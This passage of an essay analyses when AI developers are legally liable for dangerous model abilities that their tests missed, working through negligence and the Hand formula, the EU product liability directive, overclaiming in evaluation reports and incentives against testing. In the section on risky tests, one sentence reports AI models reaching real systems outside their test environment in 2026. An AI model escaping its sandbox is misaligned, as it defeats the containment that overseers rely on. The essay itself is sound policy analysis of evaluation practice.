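Negligence, the second standard, means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. In the United States it is part of tort law, which lets people sue over injuries even if they have no contract with whoever caused them. According to Lawfare, a company owes a duty of reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, so a hospital attacked with a model's help might have a claim even if it was never the developer's customer.

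The duty to test follows from the duty of care, because a developer can't guard against an ability it doesn't know about. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites the Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American law, for the rule that people with superior skill or knowledge must take correspondingly greater care. So if a leading laboratory knows that larger token budgets reveal more ability, it can't excuse a small budget by pointing out that an ordinary software company would have used one.

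It is less clear how much following common practice protects a developer. A writer in Noema argued before GPT-5 came out that a developer that did all the standard testing would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew their safeguards were unlikely to hold. This is plausible, since the injured person has to prove that the developer neglected some precaution. But American courts ask whether the developer took reasonable care, which may require more than common practice. If every company stopped testing while scores were still rising steeply, they could all be negligent.

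The injured person must also prove causation, which means showing that better tests would have found the ability and that the developer would then have done something that prevented the harm. If the attacker could have used another company's model just as easily, the claim may fail.

Some lawyers think negligence law can't deal with abilities that nobody could have predicted. Ramakrishnan discusses law professor Gabriel Weil's argument that courts can't fault a developer for omitting a precaution if no known precaution would have helped. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model may itself have been careless, given how much risk remained. He found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that a model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers instead say they took reasonable precautions. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide,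 OpenAI replied that it had tested thoroughly and that "GPT-4o passed that testing". That case concerns a model's behaviour rather than a hidden ability, but the defence raises the same question of how good the tests were.

Few people outside the companies could answer that question in court. Ramakrishnan points out that former employees of the leading laboratories founded many of the independent testing organisations, which also depend on the laboratories for access to models. If a model had clearly malfunctioned, he would let the case reach the jury without further evidence of carelessness. This rule might not help much with under-elicitation, because a model that skilfully helps an attacker may be working as its user wants. It could help if the developer had led people to expect that the model couldn't or wouldn't give such help.

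### How much testing is reasonable?

In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand considered how much care a barge owner should have taken to stop the barge from breaking loose. His reasoning became the Hand formula, under which it is negligent to leave out a precaution if

$$B < PL$$

Jaeger (2025), in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs*, defines $B$ as the burden of the precaution, $P$ as how much more probable the harm is without it, and $L$ as the expected cost to society if the harm occurs. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* explains that $P$ has to be the difference the precaution makes because precautions rarely remove a risk completely.

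Suppose, with invented figures, that another $2 million of testing would reduce the chance of a $500 million harm from 3% to 2%. Then $PL$ is $0.01 \times \$500$ million, so the testing saves $5 million in expectation. That is more than the testing costs, so skipping it would be negligent.

The one-point reduction is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Testing prevents harm only if the model has the ability, the tests find it, and the developer's response works. Let $q$ be the probability that the model has an ability that earlier tests missed, $d$ the chance that the new tests would find it, and $h$ the reduction in the chance of harm if the developer finds it and adds safeguards. Then

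$$P = qdh$$

If $q$ is 20%, $d$ is 50% and $h$ is ten percentage points, $P$ is one point. If the new tests had only a 20% chance of finding the ability, $P$ would be 0.4 points and the testing would be worth $2 million, which is what it costs. A developer that has already tried the best methods can therefore eventually stop testing without being negligent, even though the model might still have a dangerous ability.

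The burden also includes any benefits that people lose because of the precaution. In the example, the tests have a 10% chance of finding the ability. If finding it would lead to safeguards that cost $20 million in delays and lost services, the expected cost of testing rises by $2 million to $4 million, which is still less than $5 million. If the safeguards would cost $40 million, the total would be $6 million and the formula would no longer require the tests.

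#### Tests that create danger

One objection to a demanding duty to elicit is that elicitation can advance dangerous abilities. An evaluator might build a scaffold that makes a model a better attacker, or train a version to help with weapons, and a thief could steal either. During demanding tests in 2026, AI models also reached real systems outside the test environment.

This danger belongs in $B$. If the $2 million of tests had a 0.6% chance of causing the same $500 million harm, the expected harm would add $3 million and bring their expected cost to $5 million, which would cancel out the benefit. A developer can reduce the danger by isolating its tests, restricting access to fine-tuned versions and not publishing the techniques that worked. It can also stop once it has enough evidence to justify safeguards. But the objection doesn't excuse a developer that skips elicitation and releases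 the model without safeguards, because attackers can then elicit the same capabilities without any precautions.

#### Developers that can't afford the tests

A start-up may not have $2 million for testing. The formula rightly has no term for the developer's wealth, since a victim's injury is no smaller when the company is poor. But small developers often make weaker models, which makes extensive tests less valuable. If the chance of a hidden ability were 1% instead of 20%, the same tests would be worth only $250,000, and the start-up could reasonably do something cheaper. AISI's security runs with large token budgets cost about $10 each on average, so a useful first check needn't be expensive.

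The objection is harder to answer for a small company with a very capable model. It could share the cost with others, ask an outside institute for help, or limit access until somebody has tested the model. A company that adapts another developer's model can start from the original test results, but it should test again for anything its fine-tuning might have added or revealed. If none of this is possible, the company shouldn't release the model widely.

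#### Whether courts really use the formula

Wright (2003), in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the 'Hand Formula'*, argues that legal academics invented this kind of test and that it doesn't match what courts do. In the United States, a jury usually decides what was reasonable, so Jaeger gave simple negligence cases to 1,046 people in five experiments and told them the values of $B$, $P$ and $L$ in plain language. The participants judged defendants more harshly when the precaution was worth its cost. But a higher risk, and especially a higher probability of harm, also made them harsher, whether or not the precaution was worth it. Risk still had this effect when Jaeger told them what a cost-benefit analysis recommended.

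A developer that skipped an expensive test might therefore lose before a jury even if a cost-benefit calculation justified skipping it. The same result could favour a developer whose model had a tiny chance of causing an enormous catastrophe, since jurors may pay more attention to the small probability than to the size of the harm. Jaeger didn't test such cases, so this is only a guess.

There is also a moral objection to adding everyone's costs and losses together. Suppose extra tests would cost $10 million, which the developer would pass on to ten million customers at $1 each. The tests would remove a 1% chance that 50 people each suffer an injury valued at $10 million. The expected saving is $5 million, so on the usual reading the developer may skip the tests. In *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, Atiq would first compare individuals, starting with the person who bears the greatest burden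 and the one who faces the greatest expected injury. Skipping the tests would save each customer $1 but leave each potential victim with an expected loss of $100,000, so on that comparison the developer should run them. This seems the better approach to dangerous abilities, where a model's users enjoy the benefits and strangers may suffer the harm.

### The problem of hindsight

After an attack, people know which prompt worked. It then seems obvious that the developer should have tried it, and trying one prompt takes almost no effort.

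This comparison is unfair because the developer didn't know which of many possibilities would matter. Suppose that, at the time of release, there were 40 equally promising ideas left to try, each costing $200,000. Trying them all would have removed the one-point risk from the earlier example, an expected loss of $5 million, but it would have cost $8 million, so it was reasonable to stop. Someone who later discovers that idea 23 worked will compare its $200,000 cost with a $500 million disaster, but before the disaster each idea had an expected value of only $125,000.

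A reviewer can partly correct for hindsight by giving the model to a second team, as in METR's stopping rule. But this team would have only the original budget and the methods known at release, and wouldn't be told what the attacker did. If several such teams miss the ability, the first evaluators probably weren't careless. The check is imperfect because people can't forget techniques they have learned since. Dated records help, particularly if they list the ideas the evaluators considered and why they rejected them.

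### The European defence of scientific ignorance

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products without requiring proof of negligence. It covers software and applies to products that enter the market after 8 December 2026. A recital in the text from the Council of the European Union lists AI and the difficulty of gathering evidence among the reasons for replacing the old rules.

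A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. An ability the developer missed isn't a defect in itself. Skill at finding security flaws, for example, is useful in a product for defenders. The injured person would have to argue that the model was unsafe because the developer released it with that ability and inadequate safeguards.

The manufacturer can then defend itself by proving that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. Izquierdo Grau, in *Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, calls this the defence for development risks and describes it as a pillar of product liability law.

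This defence is narrower than a plea of reasonable effort. The word "objective" means that a developer can't rely on its own ignorance if others knew how to find the problem. The article also doesn't mention cost. If a known method would have revealed a dangerous ability only after $50 million of testing, the Hand formula might excuse the developer, but the European defence probably wouldn't. The European defence could succeed if nobody knew of a method that worked.

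The defence depends on what was known when the product entered the market or while the manufacturer controlled it, and control includes the ability to supply updates. A company that runs a model on its own servers keeps control of it. If a new elicitation method becomes public in March and the company does nothing, it may struggle to use the defence for an injury in September. Courts will have to decide how this applies to published weights, which the developer can't update once others have copied them.

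Under the directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better one comes out later. An injured person with a plausible claim can ask a court to make the company disclose relevant evidence, which could include its test records. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company may try to rebut these presumptions.

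The directive leaves out many harms that risk thresholds address. It compensates individuals, not companies, and excludes property used only for professional purposes, so it wouldn't cover most of the losses from an attack on a bank. It does cover deaths and injuries, and a company can't reduce its liability because a third party, such as an attacker, also contributed. Member states may withdraw the scientific-knowledge defence, either by keeping existing laws that do so or by passing new ones for specific categories of product if the public interest justifies them. A developer could therefore win in one country and lose in another on the same facts.

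### Claiming more than the tests showed

The third standard depends on what the developer claims. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* recommends asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. Its example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions that people often use to support inflated claims about reasoning. Safety claims can have the same problem. For example, a developer might find that a model solved 55 of 100 tasks with 5 million tokens each, then say that the model can't help attackers, which is a claim about every prompt, tool and budget that an attacker might use.

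In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose requiring developers to state the assumptions behind their evaluations. For an existing model, the developer would have to defend its list of possible routes to harm, its choice of test tasks and the adequacy of its elicitation. They think a developer may be able to justify a claim of adequate elicitation for misuse if its evaluators have better access to the model than the public does. They don't see how anyone can currently justify such a claim for harm caused by a model acting on its own.

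Developers also use tests to argue that their next model will be safe to build. Here they typically look for precursor abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart list further assumptions behind this approach:

- The developer has considered the threats that future models could pose.
- The dangerous ability can't appear without the precursor.
- The test tasks measure the precursor well, and the evaluators elicit it adequately.
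- The gap between the two abilities is large enough, and the tests frequent enough, to give a warning.
- The developer tracks everything that could raise a model's ability, including better data and algorithms as well as compute.
- Its forecasts are accurate.

One weak assumption can undermine the argument. For example, if a model acquires the precursor and the dangerous ability in the same training run, even perfect tests of the previous model would have given no warning.

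Under the proposal, developers would publish their assumptions and justifications, except for details that might help attackers, and independent experts would review them. Regulators could halt development, and some deployments, if the justifications were inadequate. For high-risk systems, the assumptions would have to hold with very high probability.

The obvious objection is that nobody can prove the absence of an ability, so a developer required to do so before continuing could never build anything powerful. This is a serious problem for the proposal to halt development, especially since Barnett and Thiergart think several of the assumptions can't be justified today. They would presumably accept that sufficiently dangerous systems could not be built.

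But it isn't a good objection to the third standard by itself, because a developer can avoid overclaiming without proving a negative. It can make a smaller claim, reporting that the model solved 55 tasks, that the score was still rising, that nobody tried fine-tuning, and that it therefore can't rule out a score above 65. It can then apply the safeguards anyway.

However, a developer could satisfy a rule that covered only claims by testing nothing, claiming nothing and releasing the model. The third standard therefore works best alongside a duty to make a reasonable effort. It also makes that duty easier to enforce, because an honest description of the tests shows outsiders what the developer left out.

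### Criticism of the companies' reports

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that leading developers were failing this standard. His main complaint was that they published test results without explaining why those results indicated safety. OpenAI reported that its o3 model matched or substantially outperformed human experts on three of four biology tests, yet concluded that it hadn't reached the High threshold, and didn't say what result would have changed that conclusion. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without any human scores for comparison. Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 4 was below its biological threshold, but mostly didn't explain what the cut-off scores on its tests meant.

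Stein-Perlman also found signs of poor elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for the newer Sonnet 3.7. METR had already got 0.51 from the older model, which put its score ahead of Anthropic's for the same model by ten times as much as Sonnet 3.7 improved on 3.6 in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic had noted that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's but didn't explain why, so it's unclear how much of the gap was due to elicitation.

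His other example was Google DeepMind, which first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. This is as much a problem with the target as with the testing, because without a stated number of attempts, readers couldn't know which score was relevant. The company did at least publish the correction.

None of the readers who commented identified themselves as speaking for the companies. One reasonably asked who decides what counts as a good evaluation, but most of the criticism doesn't depend on the answer, since a company can explain its own cut-off without everyone agreeing on one. Another claimed that Sonnet 4 could already find previously unknown security flaws, and that testers who couldn't get it to do so lacked skill. The reader gave no details, but if the claim is true, it supports Stein-Perlman.

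The best defence came from a reader who thought Anthropic's high cut-offs were reasonable because existing tests didn't require the long-term memory that real projects demand. A model could therefore do well on them without being dangerous in practice. On this view, under-elicitation matters less because the test scores are a poor measure of real ability, but that also makes them weak evidence of safety. The same reader couldn't see why Anthropic had treated one of its models as possibly dangerous and the other as safe.

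Some of the criticism is now out of date, because OpenAI applied the High level as a precaution and so no longer had to argue that strong biology results were harmless. The complaint about reporting has held up better. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025) compared chemical and biological test reports with a reporting standard called STREAM, and still recommended more openness where reporting was limited. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omitted the testers' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. Readers need all of these to judge whether a low score reflects the model's limits or the test's.

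### When liability rewards not looking

A legal duty to test may also discourage companies from looking for dangerous abilities. Once a company finds one, its records can help an injured person prove that the model caused the harm and that the company knew about the risk. That knowledge can also expose the company to punitive damages, which courts add to punish reckless conduct. Ramakrishnan compares this with lawsuits over toxic substances, where companies have had similar reasons not to investigate their products.

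Strict liability wouldn't solve the problem, because a company would still expect to pay more if there were evidence that its model caused the harm. A company might even prefer to publish a model's weights, because without company logs, victims would find it harder to prove which model an attacker had used.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could add damages when a company that wrongfully harmed someone had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not employed independent investigators. In the earlier example, testing costs $2 million and prevents $5 million of expected harm. Suppose victims could win only one case in five. Testing would then save the company just $1 million in expected damages, so a selfish company would skip it. If courts tripled damages when a company failed to investigate, testing would save it $3 million and become worthwhile.

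A different approach is to reward companies for looking for dangers. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report from an American advocacy group, describes offering immunity from liability in exchange for measures such as outside audits and public disclosure. This would remove much of the fear of finding a danger. But if the audit were superficial, the company would be protected without having searched thoroughly, and victims would get no compensation. Immunity should depend on the quality of the elicitation as well as on an audit, and a company that finds a danger and does nothing should lose its immunity.

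Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability alone would be enough. He wants the law to require developers to investigate their models, and independent parties to check the work before anyone is hurt. The EU's rules partly do this, while the California and New York laws rely more on disclosure. Direct requirements are probably better, since a company can't avoid them by remaining ignorant.

### Six questions for a judge

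The three standards lead to six questions. A judge has to settle first whether the ability existed, because a claim for harm from a missed ability fails if it didn't. The second question is whether methods known at the time could have found it, which determines what the developer could reasonably have done. The third and fourth are how probable it was that likely users would find the ability and how serious the harm would be, which correspond to $P$ and $L$ in the Hand formula. The fifth is the cost of more testing, which is part of $B$, and the sixth is what the developer claimed.

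The table applies them to four invented cases. In the first, the developer from the earlier example clears its model after the model solves 55 security tasks, and attackers with a larger budget later get it to do what the developer thought it couldn't. In the second, hospitals buy a model to summarise medical records, and nobody notices that two worked examples in the prompt would let the model spot dangerous drug combinations. In the third, a company tests its own model with a carefully tuned scaffold and a rival's model with a plain prompt. In the fourth, a new scaffold brings out a dangerous ability a year after a model's release.

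| Question | Threshold wrongly cleared | Useful ability never offered | Rival tested badly | Method invented later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the ability exist? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably, since the weights are the same |
| Could known methods have found it? | Yes, with more tokens | Yes | Yes, with the rival's published settings | No |
| Would likely users find it? | Yes, if they expected to profit | Perhaps | Yes, by following the instructions | Yes, once the method was public |
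| How grave was the harm? | Very | Avoidable illness | Lost sales and poor purchases | Very |
| What did the developer claim? | The model was below the threshold | The model could summarise records | Its model was better | It found no dangerous ability with the methods it listed |
| What would more testing have cost? | A few thousand dollars | A few days of work | A few hundred dollars | No reasonable sum would have been enough |

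The developer that wrongly cleared its model as below the threshold is at fault under all three standards. Testing the model with more tokens would have cost almost nothing compared with the possible harm, and the developer claimed that the model was below the threshold when it knew only how the model performed with a small budget. If it had reported that the score was still rising, it wouldn't have overclaimed, but it would still have been negligent in releasing the model without safeguards.

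**The missing feature.** A legal claim would probably fail here, even though the lost benefit could be serious. The ordinary duty is to avoid causing harm, and the developer supplied the product it had promised. No developer could test a general-purpose model for every useful task, and hospitals can experiment too. The claim would be stronger if the developer had promised to look for such features, or had told hospitals, without testing, that the model couldn't check drug combinations. The first standard would blame the developer even if it had done neither, which is a good reason not to apply that standard to useful abilities.

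**The unfair comparison.** A company has no general duty to get the best out of a competitor's model, but when it announces that its own is "better", it implies that it tested both fairly. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* describes an older example involving Google's PaLM. Step-by-step prompting usually improved other models but often made PaLM worse, so comparisons without it could make PaLM look stronger than it would be in normal use. The article also cautions that exaggerated claims aren't always deliberate, because it is hard to know how well a model performs. The company could avoid fault by using the competitor's recommended settings, or by saying plainly that it tuned only its own model, so that customers could judge the result accordingly.

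**The later method.** The original evaluators weren't negligent, and their claim was accurate because they limited it to the methods they had used. They would be at fault only under the first standard. But if the company still runs the model on its own servers, it remains responsible after release. Once the new scaffold is public, repeating the test takes little effort and the danger is foreseeable, so a company that ignores the scaffold for months could become negligent. A developer that published the weights can't recall them, so it should have allowed for better methods before publication.
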